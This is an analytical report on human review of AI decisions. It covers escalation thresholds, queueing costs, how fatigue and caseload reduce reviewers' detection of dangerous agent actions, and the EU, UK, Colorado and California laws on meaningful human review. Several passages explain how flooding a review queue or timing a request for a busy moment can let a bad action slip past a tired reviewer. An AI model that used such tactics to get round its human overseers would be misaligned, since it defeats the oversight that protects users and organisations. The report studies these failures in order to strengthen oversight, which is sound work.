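In the main experiments, a wrong answer cost 1, a review cost 0.25 and each round of waiting cost 0.03. With these values, sending one more answer to the expert in the final round costs 0.31 if no other answers are waiting and 0.91 if seven are. An answer with an even chance of being wrong is therefore worth checking when the queue is empty but not when seven answers are waiting. Learning how reliable the model is also uses up review time, because the system can find out whether an answer was right only by sending it to the expert.

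All three papers assume that reviewers never make mistakes, however long the queue. They therefore count the delay an extra case causes but leave out any loss of accuracy as the queue grows.

### A simulation that doesn't add up

Wang and Rachev tested their policy on an imaginary moderation team that receives ten tasks a minute. About a fifth of the time, the software's errors are twice as harmful as usual. They compared their policy with one that adjusts to the queue but not to drift, and with one that always uses the same risk cut-off.

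| Policy | Average cost | Average number in queue | Severe error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static cut-off | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Responds to the queue only | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Responds to the queue and drift | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

The paper reports a saving of 55% over the static policy, but its details conflict. It gives the team's capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, although five reviewers finishing 1.2 tasks a minute each can finish only 6. It also says the static policy builds up "massive queues", but the results show an average queue of 0.22 tasks.

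A queue that short means the static policy hardly used the reviewers. Each review takes 50 seconds on average, so 0.22 tasks in the system corresponds to fewer than 3% of tasks going to review, when the team could have handled 60%. The paper describes the static cut-off as chosen to minimise cost. But under the paper's own settings, a fixed cut-off at a risk score of 0.3 would send 42% of tasks to review and cost about 23 a minute. If the reported costs are also per minute, as their size suggests, this simple policy costs less than the one the paper calls optimal.

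The 55% saving is therefore poor evidence for moving thresholds. Comparing the other two policies is fairer, and the saving there is under 4%, although the severe error rate falls by almost half. The escalation rule doesn't depend on the simulation, because it follows from comparing the costs of the two choices.

### Too many cases for any threshold

Raising the threshold always shortens the queue, because more tasks go through without review. But the loss an organisation can tolerate from automated errors limits how high the threshold can go, and people must review every task above that limit. Wang and Rachev average this compulsory work over periods when the software is reliable and periods when it isn't. Some policy is both safe (losses stay within the tolerance) and stable (the queue doesn't grow forever) if the average is below the team's capacity, but no such policy exists if it is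 above.

The paper's team of five can finish 6 tasks a minute. Suppose safety requires people to review 5 of the 10 tasks that arrive each minute in normal times, and 9 of them during drift. If drift is present 20% of the time, the team must review an average of 5.8 tasks a minute, and a safe, stable policy exists. If drift is present 30% of the time, the average is 6.2, and the backlog grows without limit unless the organisation accepts more risk. A manager who believed the paper's figure of 7.5 would think the team had plenty of spare capacity.

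A stable queue also doesn't guarantee short waits. At 5.8 tasks a minute, the team works at 97% of capacity, so waits will be long, and reviews may miss any deadline set for them well before the queue becomes unstable.

However well an organisation sets the threshold, its reviewers can handle only so many cases, so it has to add capacity, reduce the number of cases or make the software reliable enough that fewer need review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) concludes that if demand for review of AI output keeps growing while capacity stays fixed, the share of cases that can enter review without an endlessly growing backlog falls towards zero. A team that can review 6 cases a minute covers 60% of them when 10 arrive each minute and 6% when 100 do. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month.

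### Less checking when more drafts are risky

So far, the queue has affected which cases reach a reviewer. It can also affect how long the reviewer should spend on each one. Bartolucci and Vivo consider a person who glances at an AI draft and judges that it contains an error with probability π. A missed error costs *K*. Spending *r* hours on review reduces the chance that the error survives to πe^(−κ*r*), where κ measures how quickly the reviewer finds errors. Each hour of review costs θ, the shadow price of attention. The reviewer wants to minimise:

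***K*πe^(−κ*r*) + θ*r***

Setting the derivative with respect to *r* to zero gives κ*K*πe^(−κ*r*) = θ. The left side is the loss that a little more review would prevent, per hour, and it shrinks as review goes on. If it is already below θ at the start, the best amount of review is none. The reviewer should therefore check a draft only if:

**π > θ/(κ*K*)**

Above that threshold, the best review time is *r* = ln(κ*K*π/θ)/κ. With *K* = 10 and κ = 2, increasing θ from 1 to 4 raises the threshold from 5% to 20%. The best review time for a draft with a 15% chance of error then falls from 33 minutes to zero.

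The threshold is also the risk of error left in every draft the reviewer checks, because further review isn't worthwhile below it. If a draft has a 40% chance of error, at the lower price the reviewer spends just over an hour on it and reduces the risk to 5%, catching seven in eight errors. At the higher price the reviewer stops after 21 minutes, when the risk is still 20%, and catches only half. The reviewer stops earlier because they are following the rule that minimises total cost, not because they are tired or careless.

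The queue determines θ. If reviewers spend a little longer on each draft, utilisation rises and every task in the queue waits longer. Bartolucci and Vivo calculate that extra waiting from the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula and multiply it by the cost of waiting. The result has (1 − ρ)² in the denominator, so it rises steeply near full load, as the delay did in the simple queue. But θ also affects the queue, because a higher θ leads to shorter reviews. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore look for a value of θ that produces the same congestion it was calculated from.

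The paper then compares two workplaces that receive the same number of drafts, 0.75 an hour, but differ in how many look risky. In the riskier workplace, θ settles at 1.32 instead of 0.43, and the threshold for checking is 32.9% instead of 10.6%. A larger number of risky drafts leads to more review and more rework from missed errors, which lengthens the queue and makes everyone's time more valuable.

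In a calculation using the paper's settings, the average draft's chance of containing an error rises from about 40% to 69%, while the average review shortens from 32 minutes to 21. Reviewers catch about 77% of errors in the first workplace and 54% in the second. The share of drafts that get no check falls from about 25% to 10% because so few now look safe, so a manager who counted only unchecked drafts would wrongly conclude that scrutiny had improved.

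The workplaces are invented and have very high error rates, and the size of the effect depends on some debatable choices. The formula for θ multiplies by the arrival rate, which seems to be a mistake because it gives a cost per hour, while the review rule needs a cost per draft. At 0.75 drafts an hour, this understates the cost of attention by a quarter at any given load.

The assumption that *K* stays fixed matters more. If missed errors return to the same reviewers as rework, a crowded queue also raises the cost of those errors, which is a reason to check more. In the example, rework takes an average of 1.5 hours. Adding its queueing cost to *K*, at the same values of θ, would give thresholds of about 8% and 17% instead of 11% and 33%. The threshold would still roughly double, but careful review would be worthwhile in more cases than the published figures suggest. The correction matters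 less where customers or another department bear the cost of a missed error, because the rework then never joins the reviewers' queue.

The model also covers only accidental errors. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that in fraud or security work, an attacker who learns the threshold can aim just below it. If a reviewer checks everything above 5% on a quiet day but only cases above 20% on a busy one, the attacker has a reason to wait for a busy day, or to create one by flooding the queue.

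## When sending more cases to review catches fewer errors

An extra case can delay the others and may also make the reviewer worse at judging them. If the reviewer's judgment declines enough, a system that sends more cases to a person will stop fewer bad ones.

### Counting the catches

Suppose a system sends *n* cases to review in a day, *b*(*n*) of them are bad, and the reviewer's detection rate at that load is *d*(*n*). The reviewer then catches *b*(*n*) × *d*(*n*) bad cases. If the system sends one more case, which has a chance *q* of being bad, the expected number of catches changes by:

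***q* × *d*(*n* + 1) − *b*(*n*) × [*d*(*n*) − *d*(*n* + 1)]**

Sending one more case to review adds a chance of catching an error in that case, but reviewers then miss some errors they would have caught in the others. The total number of errors caught falls when this loss exceeds the gain, which happens when the detection rate shrinks by a larger factor than the number of reviewed cases with errors grows.

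Suppose an organisation sends its 100 riskiest cases to review. Two are bad, and the reviewer catches 80% of bad cases, or 1.6 on average. The organisation then widens the rule to 400 cases, which contain 2.3 bad ones. If the detection rate drops to 40%, the reviewer catches only 0.92. The number of bad cases that get through nearly doubles, from 0.7 (including the 0.3 that the narrow rule never sent to review) to 1.38. The wider rule catches more bad cases only if the detection rate stays above 1.6/2.3, or about 70%.

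Only one in 1,000 of the extra cases is bad. Reviewing the first of them adds about 0.0008 catches on average, so it reduces the total number of errors caught if it lowers the detection rate by more than 0.04 percentage points. Nobody would notice a drop that small, but a fall from 80% to 40% over 300 cases averages about 0.13 points per case, more than three times as much.

Sending more cases to review can catch fewer errors even if the reviewer never gets tired. Suppose the reviewer has time to read 80 cases a day, picks them at random, catches every bad case among them and approves the rest unread. The expected number of catches is 80 times the share of cases in the queue that are bad, so adding a case that is less likely than average to be bad lowers it. In the example, catches would fall from 1.6 to 0.46 a day.

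*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) describes a similar problem in money laundering enforcement. Banks report suspicious transactions to the government, which uses the reports to decide what to investigate. A bank can be fined for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one. Higher fines therefore push banks to report transactions that are less suspicious. If a bank reports everything, its reports don't help investigators choose which cases to pursue.

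Suppose 10 of 1,000 transactions are laundering, and a bank's warning sign appears on 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Reporting only the transactions with the sign produces 108 reports, nine of which involve laundering. Reporting everything adds 892 reports but only one more laundering case, so investigators catch more laundering only if the share of reported cases they detect stays above 90% of what it was before.

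Takáts proposes charging banks a fee per report, so that they take into account how each report they file dilutes everyone else's. He points out that in the United States, fines and reports rose while prosecutions for money laundering fell, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed stable. This fits his model, but prosecutions also depend on other things, such as what prosecutors choose to pursue.

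### The full cost of one more case

The *effective cost of escalation* adds this loss of scrutiny to the two costs that Wang and Rachev count, the review fee and the delay. If each bad case that gets through costs *L*, then:

**effective cost = staff time + cost of delay + *b*(*n*) × [*d*(*n*) − *d*(*n* + 1)] × *L***

The hypothetical reviewer from earlier costs $1 a minute, spends a minute on each request and could prevent a $1,000 loss. Suppose this reviewer already has the 100 cases in the example, and one more request arrives with a one-in-1,000 chance of being bad. An idle agent costs $1 an hour, and the extra request lowers detection by 0.13 percentage points, the average drop in the example.

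| Cost of one more request | 30 requests an hour | 57 requests an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Delay | $0.07 | $6.67 |
| Lost detection on other requests | $2.67 | $2.67 |
| Total | $3.74 | $10.34 |

Reviewing the request prevents an expected loss of only 80 cents, so it isn't worthwhile at either rate. The request's chance of being bad would have to be about 0.5% to justify review at the slower rate and 1.3% at the faster one. An organisation that counted only staff time would set this threshold at about 0.125%.

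Counting both delays and missed errors in full may overstate the harm of sending more cases to review, because reviewers can reduce one by accepting more of the other. The queue grows if they read every case properly, but they can keep it short by reading less, as in the model by Bartolucci and Vivo.

### A tiring reviewer and 125 agent actions

Turan applied the idea to AI agents in June 2026, using the 125 actions described earlier. The set is deliberately difficult and includes disguised attacks, harmless commands that look dangerous and borderline cases such as installing a software package. Turan labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and every action that scored at or above a chosen threshold went to a simulated reviewer.

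The reviewer has a capacity *C*, and their reliability after ℓ reviews is:

***r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))**

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each review until the 65th, and stays at 20% from then on. Turan varied the threshold to find which escalation rate let the fewest dangerous actions through.

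| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, escalating everything lets through about 12 more of the 83 dangerous actions than the safest policy does. Turan also ran a calculation without fatigue, with a penalty of 50 points for letting through an action that should be blocked, five for letting through an action that needed approval, and one for a needless escalation. The policy with the lowest total penalty was then to escalate almost everything, so the advice to escalate less comes from the assumption that the reviewer gets fatigued.

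Turan acknowledges assuming the decline in reliability rather than measuring it. No people took part as reviewers, and the three raters mentioned earlier were AI personas. Every result comes from one small dataset labelled by one person. Under the formula, a fresh reviewer is also perfectly reliable, whereas Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts.

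The percentages of dangerous actions let through don't measure harm very well either. They count all 52 actions that needed approval as dangerous, although a careful reviewer might rightly approve many of them. Two-thirds of the set is therefore counted as dangerous, a far larger share than in ordinary work.

The result also depends on the order in which actions are reviewed. In Turan's formula, a review affects only the reviews that come after it, so harmless actions do damage by tiring the reviewer before a dangerous one arrives. If the reviewer took the actions with the highest risk scores first, each extra action would be reviewed last and affect none of the others. Escalating everything would then catch at least as many dangerous actions as any other threshold.

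A content moderation team can sort its backlog this way, but a coding agent usually needs an answer about one command before it proposes the next. Someone can also deliberately send more requests so that a bad one reaches a reviewer with little attention left.

### Earlier models of workload and fatigue

Turan credits the two main ideas to earlier papers on *learning to defer*, a branch of machine learning in which software learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. The treatment of limited workload comes from *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024). Its system, DeCCaF, estimates how likely each analyst and the software are to be right about each case. It then assigns a whole batch at once to keep the expected cost of errors low, while giving each analyst a fixed number of cases.

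In tests with nine simulated fraud analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. The analysts' chance of error depended on the case but not on how many cases they had already seen. So although the system keeps workloads within limits, it does not model how a heavy workload affects accuracy.

The paper's data still show how quickly the share of fraud among alerts falls as more cases are flagged. Alves and colleagues tuned one alert rule to flag 5% of legitimate bank account applications and another to flag 15%. About 11% of the alerts were fraudulent under the first rule and just under 6% under the second. This implies that the second rule produces about 2.8 times as many alerts but flags only 1.4 times as much fraud. Analysts would catch more fraud under the second rule only if their detection rate on flagged cases stayed above about 70% of what it was under the first.

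*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a reviewer who tires. Its system, FALCON, counts the cases it has given to a person. The simulated person's accuracy rises as they warm up, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a floor. In one example, it rises from 90% to 100% and later falls towards 70%. FALCON learns by trial and error which cases to pass on, within limits on their share of the total. Each one changes the person's later accuracy, so FALCON's choices have to account for whether to save their attention for a harder case.

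Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four other methods on a set of everyday images, scoring each by its accuracy averaged over different ways of dividing the work between person and software. When all the methods had trained on the relevant fatigue pattern, FALCON scored 5.0 points higher than the next best method if the person tired rapidly, but only 0.8 points higher if they hardly tired. In the second case, sharing the work also had no advantage over leaving it all to the person or all to the software.

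All the people in these tests were also simulated. The model treats every case as equally tiring and leaves out any recovery during a session. As a check, the researchers used a curve from a 1997 study in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. FALCON still outperformed the other methods, but the simulated reviewers were examining colon tissue images, not mammograms.

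The software in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) uses whether the person's recent answers were right, rather than assuming that accuracy follows a particular curve, so it can adapt if accuracy recovers after lunch. The paper also identifies nine real image annotators whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, although all nine had passed attention checks. Mou and colleagues chose these nine because their accuracy fell, so the finding shows that such declines happen but not how often.

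Their approach would be hard to use at an approval gate, because it requires knowing whether the person's recent answers were right, and a wrongly approved command may do no visible damage for months.

### When more review catches more

Sending more cases can still catch more errors, most obviously when reviewers have spare capacity. In Turan's model, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who gets 20 requests a day loses no reliability, so escalating everything is safest. If reviewers need to warm up, as FALCON assumes, a few extra cases could improve detection.

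Some reviewers may not tire much. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed mammograms from 1,069,566 women in the English screening programme, read by 360 experts. The experts' cancer detection rate did not change significantly over the course of reading 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mainly because of fewer false alarms, and their reading time fell from 74 seconds per woman to 55.

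The study doesn't rule out a moderate decline in detection. If the estimated effect builds up steadily, its margin of error runs from a slight improvement to a fall of about a fifth over 200 cases. Even that fall would be far less steep than the one Turan assumed, in which a reviewer with a capacity of 25 drops to 20% by the 65th case.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also describe a Norwegian study in which the rate of cancers found fell by 5% over the first 100 cases. Even if tiredness caused the whole drop, a radiologist who read 100 cases instead of 10 would find at least nine times as many cancers. When the extra cases are as likely to be bad as the existing ones, doubling the load reduces the total number caught only if it cuts the detection rate by more than half.

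The English experts chose their own pace and breaks, and reading mammograms was their job, whereas a programmer answering permission prompts is usually trying to do something else. The study also examined how long people had been working, not what happens when someone adds many harmless cases. The earlier experiments on rare targets suggest that even radiologists who don't tire could miss a larger share of cancers if cancers became rarer.

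Extra cases can also contain plenty of real problems. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) studies Italian banks before and after official inspections. Inspected banks reported more suspicious transactions, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. This is evidence against the worry that pressure on banks produces mostly useless reports. But officials may read each report less carefully when they receive more of them, so more good reports don't guarantee more catches.

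Reviewers can catch more errors even while missing a much larger share of them. In the riskier of the two workplaces that Bartolucci and Vivo compared, reviewers caught about 37 errors per 100 drafts, compared with 31 in the other, because the drafts contained many more errors. They also missed about 32, compared with nine, so a manager who counted only the errors caught would think that review was working better.

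### What a human study would have to measure

Turan calls for a study that fits the reliability curve to data from real people. Researchers would have to assign each reviewer's number of requests at random, because people who click quickly may otherwise end up with more requests. Each reviewer should also get several planted cases at random points in the session. Anthropic's testers each saw only one, so it wasn't possible to measure any one person's decline.

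The bad requests must also be equally hard to spot early and late in a session. This can be checked in the English mammography trial, because two experts read the same cases in opposite orders. Call-backs fell in both orders, so differences between the women couldn't explain the fall. The researchers also compared sessions of similar length, in case experts who chose long sessions differed from the others.

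Researchers should vary the number of requests separately from the share that are bad. Relative to a comparison group, one group could get more requests with the same share of bad ones, while another gets the same number of requests with fewer bad ones. If researchers only add harmless requests, they change both at once and can't tell whether reviewers miss bad requests because they are tired or because they expect few of them.

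The study also needs to record how often reviewers refuse harmless requests. This would show whether they have become worse at telling good requests from bad or, as in many vigilance experiments, just less inclined to report anything. The study should run for weeks and use work that matters to the reviewers, to show how much of any lost performance they recover after a night's rest.

To find the best number of cases to escalate, an organisation needs to know both the reliability curve and how many more bad cases go to review each time it lowers its threshold. Estimating the second requires closely checking a sample of the actions it currently lets through without review.

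## What the law accepts as human review, and who is blamed

Some laws on automated decisions apply only when no person was really involved. A company may therefore escape duties to the people it turns down by adding a reviewer, even one who approves every AI decision.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally forbids a bank from using software alone to refuse a loan application. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the applicant's explicit consent. A bank that relies on a contract or on consent must let the applicant put their case to a person and contest the result. If an employee clicked "confirm" on the software's refusal, the bank can argue that Article 22 does not apply.

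In the earlier invented example, approving 100 requests unread cost $8 in staff time. If one applicant in 100 would demand a reconsideration without these approvals, and each reconsideration takes half an hour at $60 an hour, the approvals save the bank $30. They therefore save more than they cost, even though they don't prevent any errors.

### Token reviewers in Europe

The EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions warn companies against "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. For the review to count as human involvement, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and has to consider all the relevant data. The guidelines also ask companies to record how far people are involved and at what stage.

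The EU Court of Justice took a different approach in December 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA would not tell her how it had weighted her information, and argued that it only calculated scores while the bank made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, she would have had to seek an explanation from a bank that didn't know how the score was calculated.

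This test depends on how closely decisions follow scores, so a lender can't pass it just by hiring someone to sign. Close agreement may only mean that the scores are right, but that matters less here than when measuring whether reviewers catch errors, because an applicant benefits from an explanation and a chance to object whether or not the score is right. It is less clear how far the ruling applies when a company's staff review its own software, because the case involved an outside agency.

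In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had failed to show that its staff's involvement in deactivating drivers' accounts was more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber had deactivated several accounts for suspected fraud and said that its staff had investigated each case, which a lower court had accepted. But Uber had not explained, for example, what qualifications and knowledge those employees had. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court treated automatic fines and deductions from drivers' pay as solely automated decisions.

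Uber lost because it didn't give the court enough evidence of its review process, though it knew how that process worked. The court didn't establish that anyone had approved a decision without reading it, so a company whose reviewers were diligent but left no record could lose in the same way.

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if it involved "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The government can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

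Britain's new law allows most solely automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. The company must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Since the law has no general ban to evade, the main risk of a nominal reviewer is that people lose these safeguards.

The statute doesn't define a good reviewer. In guidance on AI and data protection written under the older law, the UK regulator expects reviewers to weigh the recommendation and consider all the available data, as well as factors the software left out. The regulator may treat decisions as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the software, as in SCHUFA, and the company can't show that they assessed the output, as in the Uber case.

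### What the AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems even when a person makes the final decision, regardless of how involved that person was. The company that develops the system, called the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

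The EU AI Act names automation bias and requires providers to enable human reviewers to stay aware of it. Awareness is weak protection, since telling participants in Mackworth's vigilance experiments when to expect more signals didn't help.

Article 26 separately requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Providers or deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Neither article places a duty on the individual overseer.

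For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in camera footage, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. This makes one careless approval less dangerous, but two reviewers who have both seen hundreds of correct matches may miss the same wrong one.

Mitchell and colleagues observe that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but rarely consider whether they can realistically do it at each decision point. A provider could supply a clear screen, a working stop button and a warning about automation bias, and the deployer could still send each overseer 600 cases a day. The Act sets no limit on caseload, so it is debatable whether this would breach the duty of "necessary support".

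These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. That year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Neither law is much help to a developer responding to a coding agent's permission prompt. Running `npm test`, for example, isn't a decision about a person, and a general coding agent isn't normally a high-risk system.

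### Colorado's presumption

It is hard for a rejected job applicant to prove that a score changed a recruiter's mind. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, addresses this problem directly. From 1 January 2027, it applies to decisions about jobs, housing, lending, education and several other services. It covers software that "materially influences" such a decision, meaning that the software's output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor in it.

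The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main provisions. The rules presume that software had a material influence on a decision if it ranks, scores or classifies a person, or makes a recommendation about them, and the company reviews that output before or during the decision. A recruiter therefore only has to see the score to trigger the presumption.

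The employer can rebut it with evidence about the person who decided. This evidence includes an independent review of substantial information other than the software's output, "the time reasonably necessary" and the authority to carry out that review, and expertise in the subject. A decision that went against the output also counts.

In one example from the rules, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption still applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it. The law firm Fisher Phillips, which Staney quotes, says that claiming a human made the final decision is not enough by itself to rebut the presumption.

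The reference to time is recent. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two possible standards for rebutting the presumption, and neither mentioned how long the reviewer had. The addition lets the state use simple arithmetic. Suppose a recruiter has six hours to read 300 applications of 1,000 words each. At 238 words a minute, each takes about four minutes and 12 seconds, so the recruiter can finish at most 85. The employer can't truthfully say that the recruiter read all 300 in full, even if the recruiter remembers doing so.

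One of the August standards would have accepted proof that the decision-maker recorded a judgement before seeing the software's output. That record would show the person's first judgement, but not whether the software then changed their mind, as it often did in the heart-sound trial.

Counting disagreement as evidence of independent review also has a drawback. A reviewer who overruled a few scores at random would look more independent than one who checked every file and found the scores correct. Overruling one candidate's score is also weak evidence of how the reviewer treated the next candidate.

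### A second look, on request

Colorado also gives rejected people a right to "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained for the work, have authority to change the decision and consider the available primary evidence. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the software's output, and must not "default" to it. According to Staney, the company has 10 days to confirm a request and 45 days to finish the review, and AI may not assist.

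This arrangement may avoid some of the problems of an approval gate, because the reviewer sees only decisions that someone has disputed. Applicants often know facts the software lacks, such as that a debt belongs to someone with the same name, so a larger share of these decisions is probably wrong. If so, each review is worth more by the earlier formula. But many people with good grounds never ask for a review, and Cigna expected few of its patients to appeal.

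The statute requires review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules specify when a company can decline a request.

A candidate has a right to a second review only if the software materially influenced the decision, so an employer that rebuts the presumption that it did does not have to provide one. This rewards employers for reviewing properly the first time, but also for producing documents that merely look like proper review, and the candidate is unlikely to be able to tell the difference.

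The notice sent to a rejected person may not show how thorough the human review was. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would make companies describe the role of any human reviewer. One sample notice tells a student that "a human reviewer verified the outcome" of a scholarship decision. The draft would require such notices to be accurate, but a school could send that sentence whether the reviewer spent half an hour on the student's records or three seconds on the score.

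Enforcement is uncertain. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the law. Until 2030, companies will generally have 60 days to fix a violation that the attorney general considers fixable, although those that break the law knowingly or repeatedly can lose this chance. According to Staney, a court order has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that xAI had sued in April over the law's predecessor.

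Business groups wanted more certainty. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least a year before the duties begin. The state had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw points out that this offer doesn't bind it later.

The statute also excludes fraud prevention, content moderation and money laundering controls, where much high-volume review takes place. It exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, except in their role as employers. That law generally covers health insurers, so the statute mostly would not apply to refusals like Cigna's.

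### California's narrower test

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's but cover fewer systems. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's apply only when software "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision.

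If nobody meets all three conditions, a California business generally has to let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it. California businesses therefore gain more from having a recognised reviewer than Colorado employers do from just putting a person in the process. The Colorado hiring manager who interviews everyone and also sees their scores is initially presumed to be covered, while in California the same manager would probably take the employer outside the rules.

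Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* describes complaints during drafting that the definition could cover spreadsheets, calculators and any tool that merely helps a person decide. The narrow test avoids this by excluding tools that only assist people, but whether a tool is covered then depends largely on what the person does.

### Three seconds and a click

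A loan officer with ten years' experience and full power to overrule the software might still open a case, see "refuse" and click "confirm" three seconds later.

| Test | Authority and competence | Information | Time | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR guidelines | Both required | Must consider all relevant data | Not mentioned | Company must show compliance |
| EU AI Act | Both required, with training | Must be able to understand and interpret output | No minimum, only "necessary support" | Companies document the system and its oversight |
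| Colorado, rebutting the presumption | Both relevant | Independent review of substantial other information | "Reasonably necessary" time | Company must rebut |
| Colorado, review on request | Authority and training required | Must consider available primary evidence | No minimum in the statute | Company must keep records, state enforces |
| California | Authority and ability to interpret output | Must analyse output and other relevant information | Not mentioned | No presumption from seeing a score |

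The officer meets every requirement for authority and competence, as would most of Utah's judges and Cigna's doctors, whose qualifications were never the problem. These requirements exclude a junior clerk who has no power to disagree, but they have little effect on a qualified person who is in a hurry.

The information tests are more useful if they require the reviewer to consider the evidence. An officer who never opened the applicant's bank statements fails the GDPR, Colorado and California tests. But this failure is hard to detect, because a reviewer who had access to the statements leaves much the same record as one who read them. The AI Act is the least suited to this case, since Article 14 deals mainly with how the provider designed the system. Even if the bank chose a competent officer, trained them and gave them a working override button, the officer might still not read the statements.

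Colorado's reference to time is the most direct response to a three-second review. Time can't be a complete test, because some quick approvals are proper and the time recorded for a slow one can include a break. A strict minimum review time would also encourage reviewers to leave a file open while they did something else.

Who bears the burden of proof probably matters more than any single requirement. When the only record is the word "confirm", whoever has to prove what happened is likely to lose. Uber lost in Amsterdam for this reason, and Colorado's presumption puts employers in a similar position. In California, an investigator who learns that a manager saw a score still has to prove that the manager did too little to review it.

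Under the SCHUFA approach, a court could treat the credit score itself as the automated decision if the officer refuses applicants with poor scores almost every time. The court would not need records of how long the officer spent on each file or whether the officer opened it. The same reasoning would apply to a careful colleague whose decisions follow the same pattern. The applicant loses nothing by this, but a bank that had paid for thorough review might reasonably object.

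Most of these protections depend on a complaint from someone harmed by a decision, usually a refusal. If the officer approves a fraudulent application in three seconds, the applicant won't complain. Permission prompts have the same problem, since the usual failure is approving a dangerous action.

### Who takes the blame

The officer's name is on the decision, so when something goes wrong, that record may be more useful for assigning blame than for finding the cause.

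The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the reputation of the technology and the companies behind it.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because they relied on an indicator light that showed only that the machinery had sent the signal to close it. Early explanations nevertheless stressed operator error. Her other main case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots made serious mistakes, but automation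 had also left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators criticised the driver, but also Uber's safety culture and its failure to guard against operators becoming complacent. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

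The laws on automated decisions don't direct blame towards reviewers. Fines under the GDPR and the AI Act fall mainly on organisations. In discrimination cases over automated decisions, Colorado law divides fault between developers and deployers according to what each did, and cancels contracts that make one company pay for the other's discrimination. Reviewers are more likely to be disciplined by an employer or professional body or, as in Arizona, prosecuted in a criminal court.

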